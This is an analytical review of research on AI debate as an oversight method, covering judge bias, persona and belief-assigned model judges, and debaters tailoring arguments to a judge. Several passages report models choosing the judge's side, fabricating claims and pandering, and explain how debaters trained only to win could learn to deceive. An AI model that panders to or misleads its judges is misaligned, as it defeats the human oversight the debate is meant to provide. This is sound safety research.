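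In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the arguments on each side. Across conditions, people supported a policy more when they rated the arguments for it as stronger relative to those against (correlations of 0.79 and 0.90). The correlation was weaker in models, for example 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini. Pate and colleagues treat this as a sign that models assess arguments inconsistently. It could also mean that models' ratings of arguments depend less on whether they favour the policy, because people who like a policy tend to rate the arguments for it highly, which would raise the human correlation.

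Several models declined to answer more often under some cues than others. In the energy experiment, how often three of them declined depended on which goal the prompt was meant to induce. A judge that abstains selectively could skew a set of verdicts even if every verdict it gives is fair.

### A model's own politics

Pate and colleagues cite several studies that found that models lean left politically, so they compared the models with Democrats wherever the original experiments reported the parties separately. They also cite work that found that models favour certain news outlets. A debater could exploit this by quoting those outlets.

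But a model that gives left-leaning answers to opinion questions may still judge arguments fairly. The lean could affect its prior odds, its preference term *m*, or neither. These replications can't settle which, because nobody can mark an opinion on oil drilling right or wrong. A better test would keep the numbers in a table fixed and swap the column headings, as Kahan and colleagues did. If a model with no persona misread the table more often when the right answer suited conservatives, and did so on many subjects, its political lean would probably be affecting its verdicts.

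### What a persona changes

Assigning a persona can lower a model's accuracy as well as change its politics. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, including "a lifelong Republican", "a religious person" and "a physically-disabled person", and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one set than the same model playing "a human". The religious persona's accuracy was more than 35% lower on average, and 69% lower on college chemistry. GPT-4-Turbo was less affected, but 42% of its personas still showed a drop.

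These errors aren't motivated reasoning, because nobody's loyalties give them a reason to want a wrong answer in chemistry. The model was acting on stereotypes about what such people can do. More than half of the disabled persona's errors were refusals to answer, and in some of these the model gave the disability as its reason. The prompts were partly responsible, since one told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". However, adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes barely helped.

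These models are old, but the problem applies to any test of persona judges. If a Republican persona misreads a table about gun control, the prompt may have made the model partisan or just worse at reading tables. The skin cream version of Kahan and colleagues' task can distinguish these explanations. A persona that also misreads the skin cream table is a poor reasoner, while one that misreads only unwelcome gun data resembles a partisan.

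Pate and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 paper by Saloni Dash and coauthors, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. Pate and colleagues say it shows that models given traits such as political affiliation behave in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. But when they added demographic personas to their own fracking and nanotubes experiment, the models still failed to reproduce the human results. Both findings could be true, since a persona might bias a model toward its assigned side without making it respond to the same cues as a person does.

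### Persona judges in the COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues built their personas from real people. They took each human judge's age, education, politics, religion and other details, along with yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, and told GPT-4o that it was this person. It then judged debates on the claims that the human judges had assessed. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of judge after a debate:

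| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |

Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced models. But it isn't obvious why a persona would make GPT-4o more accurate. A persona adds no medical knowledge, and about half of these personas were sceptics who believed, among other things, that vaccines don't work.

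The prompts differed in another way that could explain it. Rahman and colleagues told persona judges to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims that lacked a proper citation. The judges without personas had a looser instruction to consider how well the debaters used their sources. The researchers also found accurate sources much easier to collect than misinformation, so a strict citation rule would probably favour the honest debater. They would need to give both kinds of judge the same rules to find out what the persona itself contributed.

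The personas also did little to make GPT-4o agree with the people it was imitating. After debates, it gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Some agreement is inevitable because both are usually right. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time without a persona and 78.5% with one. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 58% of claims without a persona (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302) and 61% with one. Actual agreement was about 10 points higher than this without a persona, but only about 5 points higher with one.

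In consultancy, the persona judges did resemble their human counterparts more closely, and agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%. A persona may capture part of how a person responds to a single adviser, but the prompts also differed in consultancy.

### Judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs more directly. For each of their ten scientific topics, they told a model judge that it held a true or false general belief, such as that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The judge then answered a specific question before and after a debate, as the human judges had. Other judges were assigned no belief. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debate. For three of the models, the middle column is calculated from the published averages of two equal groups.

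| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Without an assigned belief, these models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Only GPT-5.2's improvement is hard to explain by chance. Three small open models lost accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

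Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and the open models too far behind. This doesn't fit the human judges well, because they improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind. A simpler explanation for the human gains is that people knew less at the start and so had more to learn.

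When assigned beliefs, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 show attitude polarization. After reading the same debates, judges who started with the truth moved closer to it, and those who started with a falsehood moved further from it. For Sonnet 4, chance could explain the change in either group. But when the second question concerned a different part of the same topic, the rightly primed judges went from 88.9% to 96.5% and the wrongly primed from 14.6% to 5.6%, both statistically significant changes. The evidence is also fairly clear for GPT-5.2, whose wrongly primed judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one 28 times and from wrong to right only 6 times.

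The log-odds equation gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If the debates affected both of Sonnet 4's groups equally and *m* pushed each group toward its assigned belief, the accuracy figures imply an *m* of about 0.42, roughly twice what the misread tables implied for people, and a debate effect close to zero (−0.13). For the human judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate group, the same calculation gives a debate effect of 0.77 toward the truth and an *m* of −0.39, so people tended to move away from their initial belief. Part of the negative *m* probably comes from people who guessed the first time, since a second guess would on average bring both groups closer to 50%.

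Sonnet 4 followed its assigned belief less closely in consultancy than in debate, so the role alone didn't determine its verdicts. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among rightly primed judges and rose from 11% to 21% among wrongly primed ones, as if both deferred somewhat to the consultant. Kunda's account of human reasoning may explain the difference. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it. A debate always contains a speech in favour of the assigned belief, whereas half of the consultants argued only against it.

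Sonnet 4 also became less confident after reading the arguments, even in the groups whose accuracy rose, whereas the human judges had become more confident. Judging by its reported confidence, the wrongly primed model did not stick to its answer because it was growing more certain.

Carro and colleagues also tried to assign beliefs without relying on a prompt. In the three open models, they could alter the activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They recorded these while the model answered science questions as a particular character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, and subtracted the averages from its ordinary answers. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v*. While the model judged, they adjusted each activation *h* in a block of layers:

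*h* → *h* + max(τ − *h*·*v*, 0) *v*

Here *h*·*v* measures how far the activation already points toward the character. If it is below the threshold τ, the formula adds the difference, and otherwise it changes nothing. This method had little effect on its own. The models' first answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no effect. A prompt that stated the belief reached 76%. The characters also relied on stereotypes, with an atheist biologist representing true beliefs and a Christian conservative representing false ones. The method therefore risked changing the model's apparent competence along with its opinion, as in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Debate lowered the open models' accuracy by 8 to 11 points on average, whichever way Carro and colleagues assigned the belief.

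### Why the two studies differ

Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were more accurate than the same model without a persona. In Carro and colleagues' study, the five commercial models were 51% to 61% accurate after a debate when assigned a belief, compared with 79% to 96% without one. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

The most important difference is probably how closely the assigned belief was tied to the question. A sceptical persona in the COVID-19 study believed that masks don't work, but that belief had no bearing on whether men have more antibodies than women, so GPT-4o could stay in character and still answer correctly. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that the false general belief would lead to the false specific answer, which meant that a judge who stayed in character got the question wrong. For example, a judge who thinks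 nobody has built a supersonic aircraft can hardly accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights.

The models also had more prior knowledge of Carro and colleagues' topics. GPT-4o could answer 86% of those questions correctly before any debate, so a wrongly primed judge's mistakes usually came from the prompt, and the honest debater was repeating facts that the model already had but was not using. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o without a persona reached only 69.8% accuracy even after a debate, which suggests that the debaters had more new information to offer. Carro and colleagues similarly propose that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

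The instructions may also have affected the results. Carro and colleagues asked the judge to respond authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model might find these requests contradictory. GPT-5.2 may have resolved the conflict by staying in character and Gemini 2.5 Pro by revising, in which case the table partly measures which instruction each model prioritized and is a poor measure of how they weigh evidence. Rahman and colleagues described the person at length in their prompt but then asked for an "analytical and objective tone", which may have undone much of the description's effect.

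The disagreement also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o for their persona judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with an assigned belief gained significantly from debate, rising from 53.8% to 60.9% across both groups. Most of the unfavorable results come from Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2.

### Standing in for real partisans

If model judges with assigned beliefs are to replace people in experiments, they should at least start from similar positions and respond to debate in a similar way. Carro and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, because people and models judged debates from the same set. The table covers only judges who began with the false general belief:

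| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

From the start, people's specific answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models assigned a belief by prompt. Someone may vaguely think that nobody has 3D-printed an organ and still guess correctly about a particular army project, but a model that has just read a statement of its own beliefs tends to apply it to every question.

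In this experiment, debate seemed to entrench false beliefs in GPT-5.2 but correct some of them in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer who tested only one of these models could be misled about the other. Because even the direction of the change depends on the model, developers can't apply the same correction to all of them. The human judges changed their minds more readily than the wrongly primed judges in any of the four models.

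These human judges weren't partisans either, since they had weak opinions on unfamiliar subjects. But the randomized experiments on gun laws, the minimum wage and capital punishment suggest that committed partisans wouldn't be as stubborn as the models, because people with settled views mostly moved with the evidence. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 behaved more like the polarizing partisans that psychologists once expected than like the people in those experiments.

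Persona judges may also be too similar to one another. Pate and colleagues cite research in which simulated survey answers varied less than real ones, even when the models had personas. A hundred simulated Republicans could therefore agree about a debate more than a hundred real Republicans would.

Such judges can still be useful for finding problems cheaply. A developer could show thousands of debates to judges assigned opposite beliefs, pick the debates where the belief changed the verdict most, and show those to people who actually hold the beliefs. The estimate of how often debate works would have to come from human judges.

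## What happens when debaters tailor arguments to the judge?

In the debates about bioprinting and supersonic aircraft, neither debater knew what the judge believed. In regular use, debaters would often know this. Developers might describe the judge in the prompt, the judge might reveal her views in her questions, or a debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the same people could learn their views.

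A debater that knows the judge's beliefs and interests can use them in three ways. Suppose a city asks whether to close a shopping street to cars, and the judge owns a shop there and fears losing customers. If the debater can pick its own answer, it could take her side and argue for keeping the street open to cars. If it is arguing for the closure, it could focus on what matters to her, mentioning that sales rose 5% on a similar street and leaving out the cleaner air. Or it could falsely tell her that sales there rose 50%.

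Debaters can tailor arguments to a judge by misstating facts, by selecting the considerations that matter most to her, or by arguing for the answer she already favors. Only the first gives her false information. The second may even help her, since true facts about what matters to her are probably what she most needs to know. The third is possible only if the rules let debaters choose their side, and it does more harm in consultancy, where nobody argues for the other answer.

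### Appeals to the judge's own values

Psychologists have studied one way of tailoring arguments, called moral reframing, in detail. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) describes it as arguing for something the listener would typically oppose by appealing to the listener's own values. The original 2015 experiments relied on evidence that American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

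People seldom reframe their arguments unprompted to fit their audience's values. In one study, researchers asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered a chance of a $50 bonus for persuasive ones. Of these arguments, 74% appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones. Conservatives who wrote for liberals did much the same.

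In four more experiments, each with roughly 260 to 300 people, participants read a ready-made article and then gave their opinion on a five-point scale. The table shows how much more support the reframed article produced, for people well to the left or right of the average participant:

| Position | Readers | Reframed appeal | Compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness article | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
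| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority article | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness article | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Article about skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness | Article about neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

All five differences favour reframing, though three of the intervals come close to zero. The comparisons with skiing and neckties are the most useful because they show that the reframed article raised support and that the difference didn't come from the usual article lowering it.

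The line between selecting considerations and bending facts isn't always clear in these materials. The purity article's case for universal health care was that uninsured people mean more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans". Some of that may be true, but it could easily give a judge a false idea of how large the risk is.

Later experiments have mostly supported moral reframing, but the largest test went against it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models randomly assigned to use moral reframing, one of eight persuasion strategies, did significantly worse than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, in which researchers wrote the articles and tested beforehand that they expressed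 the right value. A model in conversation has to work out what the listener values, and moral appeals may leave less room for facts.

### Does it help to know who is listening?

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 participants each debated either a person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had information such as the participant's age and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The abstract also gives this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement (odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to 64.4%).

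In that comparison, the opponent is both a machine and better informed, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The same conversion gives a win rate of about 60% against GPT-4 without the data, with an interval from 49% to 69%, so personal data may have helped a good deal or not at all.

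Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made the cleaner comparison with written messages. GPT-4 wrote each American participant a message on one of four political issues, using up to nine facts about the person, such as age, religion and party. Other participants received the best message GPT-4 could write for anyone, or one tailored to facts that weren't true of them. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a control group, in percentage points:

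| Message | Shift |
|---|---|
| Written for anyone | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to somebody else | 3.12 |

The generic and correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness (p = 0.226), but the generic message was significantly more persuasive than the wrongly tailored one (p = 0.016). Using more facts about the reader didn't reliably help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of people of a given age and party crudely or inaccurately. A debater that tailors its arguments to such stereotypes could lose votes.

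Other studies also disagree about whether tailoring works. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's messages changed attitudes and intended behaviour across marketing, politics and health when they matched readers' psychological traits, such as personality and moral values. When critics warned against reading too much into Hackenburg and Margetts's null result, the two agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it doesn't prove personalisation fails.

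### How large the effect is

The 2025 experiments on 707 issues measured the effect most precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising. They added the participant's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with such information, or used it to help a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes had much larger effects:

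| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Second model picks the best reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of one message | 2.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The kind of personalisation most relevant to debate is adding the starting opinion and reasons to the prompt, because a developer would disclose these about a judge. If the 100-point opinion scale behaved like a probability near one half, 0.43 points would be a shift of about 0.02 in log-odds, roughly a tenth of the *m* implied by the misread tables.

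### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies use the same comparison. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing an informed machine with people, whereas the other experiments compared informed machines with uninformed ones. The corrected figure for personal data alone is so imprecise that it's compatible with a tiny effect. For example, if the final opinions of people who started with the same opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 0.43 points would make the personalised version win about 50.6% of untied comparisons, well inside the corrected interval of 49% to 69%.

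*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalisation may help more over several turns than in a single message, and conversations do persuade better than single messages. But the 0.43-point effect of personalisation came from conversations, so the single-message format can't explain why it was so small. One reason may be that a model without personal data can still adapt to what the person says. The comparison would then measure only the value of knowing the listener in advance, and the total effect of tailoring could be larger. Debaters could adapt in the same way to a judge who asks them questions.

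The size of tailoring's effect also depends on the outcome measure. In the moral reframing experiment on military spending, which used five-point scales for both measures, liberals rated the fairness article 0.93 points more persuasive than the loyalty article, but their support for the spending differed by only 0.52 points. Rewarding debaters for how persuasive their speeches seem would therefore probably encourage tailoring more than rewarding them for changing the judge's belief.

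The effect of tailoring may also depend on what the message is tailored to. The positive results mostly involve values or personality, while the null result of Hackenburg and Margetts involves demographic facts. This explanation is plausible, because it is hard to predict from a person's age which arguments she will find convincing. However, knowing her own reasons for her opinion should help a great deal, and the prompts that included those reasons added less than a point.

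### Facts persuade more, whether or not they are true

Successful models made many claims instead of tailoring their arguments. Across the strategies in the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

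The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to make models more persuasive. Telling Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

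In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, shifted opinions by 8.3 points. AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and typing speed, the models did no better than the debaters did after coaching. These limits cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

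The human persuaders gained no visible advantage from appealing to the listener's values. They reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to values with people whom facts would not have persuaded.

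The 2026 experiments suggest that persuaders lose little by making false claims when nobody rebuts them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. The effect on opinion had mostly faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI. This fading wouldn't protect a debate, because the judge gives her verdict straight away.

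### Models that choose the judge's side

None of these persuaders could choose a side to suit the listener. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), the group behind the bioprinting debates, had given models that choice in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

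The researchers then told a model that it would have to persuade a particular judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They described each judge as someone who would probably disagree with the model. For instance, if a model put duty ahead of revenge, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

All four models rarely abandoned their own answer without a description of the judge, but did so far more often when they read one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy than in debate, whereas OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more in debate. Having an opponent therefore doesn't reliably discourage a model from choosing the judge's side.

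The debaters addressed a judge described to them as a vindictive person, but another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the verdicts. Its prompt left out the description and told it to be analytical and objective. The experiment therefore shows that models try to tailor their arguments to the judge, but it can't show whether doing so helps them win.

Carro and colleagues also had the four models debate each other, each arguing both sides of every question. Every model won more often when it defended the side it believed. The researchers see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a model arguing against its own belief is lying in a subjective sense, even if the question has no correct answer.

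The result may also be explained by the judge already agreeing with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it in about 85% of its verdicts on average. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. Most of the questions were moral scenarios on which language models probably agree, such as whether to search the internet for answers during an exam. If the debaters and the judge all think cheating is wrong, a model that argues against cheating is defending its own belief and also telling the judge what the judge already thinks. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have needed to measure the judge's beliefs too and look at questions where the judge and the debater disagreed.

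Another of their findings fits this explanation. They had a different model, GPT-5, compare each debater's arguments for and against its own belief, and it rated the arguments against that belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. But the arguments GPT-5 rated higher lost more debates, which would be odd unless the verdicts depended heavily on which conclusion the judge preferred. If so, models that switched to the imaginary judge's side were often moving away from what the real judge believed.

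### When the opponent can answer

In a debate, both sides can tailor, and their efforts may cancel out. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the arguments favour the true answer 3 to 1, and she has an *m* of 0.5 against it. Suppose also that well-chosen considerations add 0.4 in log-odds to whichever side uses them:

| Who tailors | Probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 0.65 |
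| Both debaters | 0.65 |
| Only the dishonest debater | 0.55 |

If both debaters tailor equally well, the judge's own bias remains, but tailoring doesn't add to it. The moral reframing experiments hint that the result might be better, because tailoring mostly helped the side that the reader opposed. Conservatives supported military spending about equally whichever article they read, and liberals supported same-sex marriage about equally after any of the three articles, though slightly more after the fairness article than the loyalty one. If judges respond similarly, tailoring helps a debater more when arguing for a truth the judge resists than for a falsehood the judge already favors. However, liberal support for same-sex marriage was already near the top of the scale, so the usual arguments had little room to raise it. Whether honesty would remain a trained debater's best strategy also depends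 on how the judge's preference changes the game's incentives.

In the closest experimental test, the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o judges with an assigned persona were about as accurate when both debaters knew the persona as when neither did. But the judges' strict citation rule may have protected them from tailored arguments, and it may be harder or easier to tailor arguments to a model told to act like a sceptic than to a real sceptic.

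Exposing the tailoring is another possible defence. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings that a political advertisement might be targeting their personality, but the warnings did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of targeting. A pop-up is only a general caution, whereas an opposing debater could explain what is wrong with the message and what it leaves out.

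How well exposure works should depend on the kind of tailoring. An opponent can answer a distorted fact by quoting the source, which gives the judge something that listeners in the 2026 experiments lacked. It can't refute a true point chosen to please the judge, but it can add the points the other side left out. Either response requires a turn after the claim appears. When Carro and colleagues' debaters spoke one after the other, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models, so speaking last is an advantage in itself. Simultaneous speeches remove that advantage, but then nobody can answer a claim made in the final round.

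An opponent can't tell from the transcript that a model chose its side to please the judge, but a developer can find out by asking the model the same question without describing the judge, as Carro and colleagues did. It would be simpler not to describe the judge to debaters at all. Without a description, the models in that study rarely abandoned their own answers, but they had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. If most judges in a training pool share a view, debaters rewarded based on those judges' verdicts would learn that view even without a description.

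## Can the honest debater still win against the judge's preference?

A debater that has learned what the judge wants to hear can still lose if its opponent has strong enough evidence. To find out how strong, put the log-odds model into a game in which developers reward whichever debater the judge picks. The judge starts at even odds and dislikes the truth, so her preference term *m* counts against it. The honest debater wins only if

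log likelihood ratio of the arguments > *m*

The ratio is the net result after both sides have made their best arguments. If *m* is 1.5, the arguments must favour the truth by more than about 4.5 to 1, so at 4 to 1 the honest debater still loses despite having a much better case.

A judge who also starts out doubting the truth raises the requirement further, because her prior odds and her preference multiply. The table gives the ratio that the honest debater has to exceed:

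| *m* against the truth | Source of the value | Judge gives the truth 0.50 at first | Judge gives the truth 0.20 at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | People misreading political tables | 1.2 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.42 | Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief | 1.5 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 1.5 | Illustration | 4.5 to 1 | 17.9 to 1 |

At the human value of 0.19, the judge's preference hardly matters except in close debates. But that value is a group average, and the nine-point gap behind it could come from a slight bias in everyone, or from nine people in a hundred who always pick the answer they prefer and 91 who have no bias. In the second case, an honest debater with moderately good evidence for the unwelcome answer would persuade the 91 but never the nine. The average doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and these people weren't facing an opponent trained to exploit them.

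### Preferences unrelated, aligned and opposed to the truth

If the evidence is always 3 to 1, as in the earlier example, an *m* of 1.5 decides every verdict. If the evidence varies in strength, the damage also depends on how often it is weaker than *m*. Suppose a developer has four equal groups of questions, in which the arguments favor one answer by a net ratio of 1.5, 3, 9 and 19 to 1, respectively. Starting from even odds, the favored answer is true 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time. A judge with an *m* of 1.5 follows the arguments in the last two groups and picks her preferred answer in the first two.

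| Judge | Right when evidence is weak | Right when evidence is strong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 67.5% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Preference unrelated to the truth (preferred answer true 50% of the time) | 50% | 92.5% | 71% |
| Preference aligned with the truth (75%) | 75% | 92.5% | 84% |
| Preference opposed to the truth (25%) | 25% | 92.5% | 59% |

A judge's preference makes verdicts less accurate even when it is unrelated to the truth and so favours the true answer as often as the false one. The preference changes a verdict only when the arguments favour the other answer. Because the arguments favour the true answer more often than not, most of these changes replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

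The judge with the aligned preference does best, though on the weak half she would have been right as often without hearing the debate. Such a preference makes test results hard to interpret, because researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, where people have probably had more chance to come to prefer the true answer. A judge's preference could therefore be aligned on the test questions but unrelated or opposed to the truth on the questions developers need her to judge.

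### What winning teaches the debaters

If the debaters can choose their own answers, rewarding them for winning trains them to predict the verdict. They learn to follow the evidence on the strong half of the questions above, and to give the answer the judge prefers on the weak half, regardless of the evidence. Two well-trained debaters would then give the same answer, and their agreement would look like a sign that it was right. Assigning the sides prevents this, but on the weak half the honest debater still gets no reward for better arguments when the judge prefers the wrong answer.

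People respond to such a reward too. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, told some participants the answers to factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration. These senders then chose to send another participant either a true or a false message, sometimes knowing which party that person supported. The receiver rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler paid some senders more for higher ratings, and they were 7.3 percentage points more likely than the others to send a false message, an increase of about a third. They told the extra lies mainly when the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party. Senders whose pay didn't depend on the rating took no account of party. Receivers knew how their sender was paid but trusted both kinds of sender equally.

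In a second experiment, most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party when the question was political, and they used the information to send more falsehoods. They also overestimated how much party affected the ratings. A debater may therefore overestimate a judge's political bias and pander to it more than helps it win, at least until training corrects the estimate.

Thaler's model gives a condition for honesty. Suppose the receiver expects the truth but marks down unwelcome messages by λ/2, where λ measures his bias. If the sender values a full rating at γ, telling an unwelcome truth costs her γλ/2. She tells it only if her own dislike of lying, τ, is worth at least that much:

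τ ≥ γλ/2

A debater trained only to win has a τ of zero, so in this game any bias would make it lie. But Thaler's receivers saw only a message, with no opponent to contest it. In a debate, the opponent's evidence has to replace τ as the reason for honesty, and it does so only when it outweighs *m*. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, a theoretical paper from 2020, also compares wishful receivers with unbiased ones, and finds that wishful receivers are easier to persuade when the sender promotes what they favour.

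### How long the debate has to be

The honest debater may be able to outweigh *m* by presenting more evidence. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model in which the length of the debate decides whether the truth wins. The answer to a question depends on a set of facts. Each side gets *N* arguments, and each argument reveals one fact. The judge can check the facts, so the debaters gain nothing by misstating them, but they choose which ones to reveal. A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

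If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the best strategy is to give the true answer. This should hold even for a judge with a fixed *m*, but not for one who dismisses unwelcome facts.

The guarantee disappears when there is one more relevant fact than a debater has turns, and in the worst case the debate settles on an answer as wrong as possible. One kind of example is what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question. Suppose the honest debater claims that all five parts of a program work, and the judge initially thinks each part is as likely to be faulty as sound. The debater needs five turns to prove the claim, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. After four turns, an unbiased judge gives the claim a probability of 0.50, and a judge with an *m* of 1.5 against it gives it 0.18. A fifth turn would make both judges certain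 of the claim.

Most real arguments fall short of proof. Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that are independent evidence, whose strengths add up as in the log-odds model. Each debater then does best by using its *N* strongest arguments. Suppose the honest debater has plenty of arguments worth 3 to 1 each, while the opponent has one worth 4 to 1, one worth 2 to 1, and no other useful ones.

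| Arguments per side | Net ratio for the truth | Verdict of an unbiased judge | Verdict with an *m* of 1.5 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1 | False answer | False answer |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1 | True answer | False answer |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | True answer | False answer |
| 4 | 10.1 to 1 | True answer | True answer |

The biased judge needs a debate twice as long. The extra length helps in this example because the honest debater has more good arguments. If the honest debater had one excellent argument and the opponent had many middling ones, a longer debate would hurt the honest debater.

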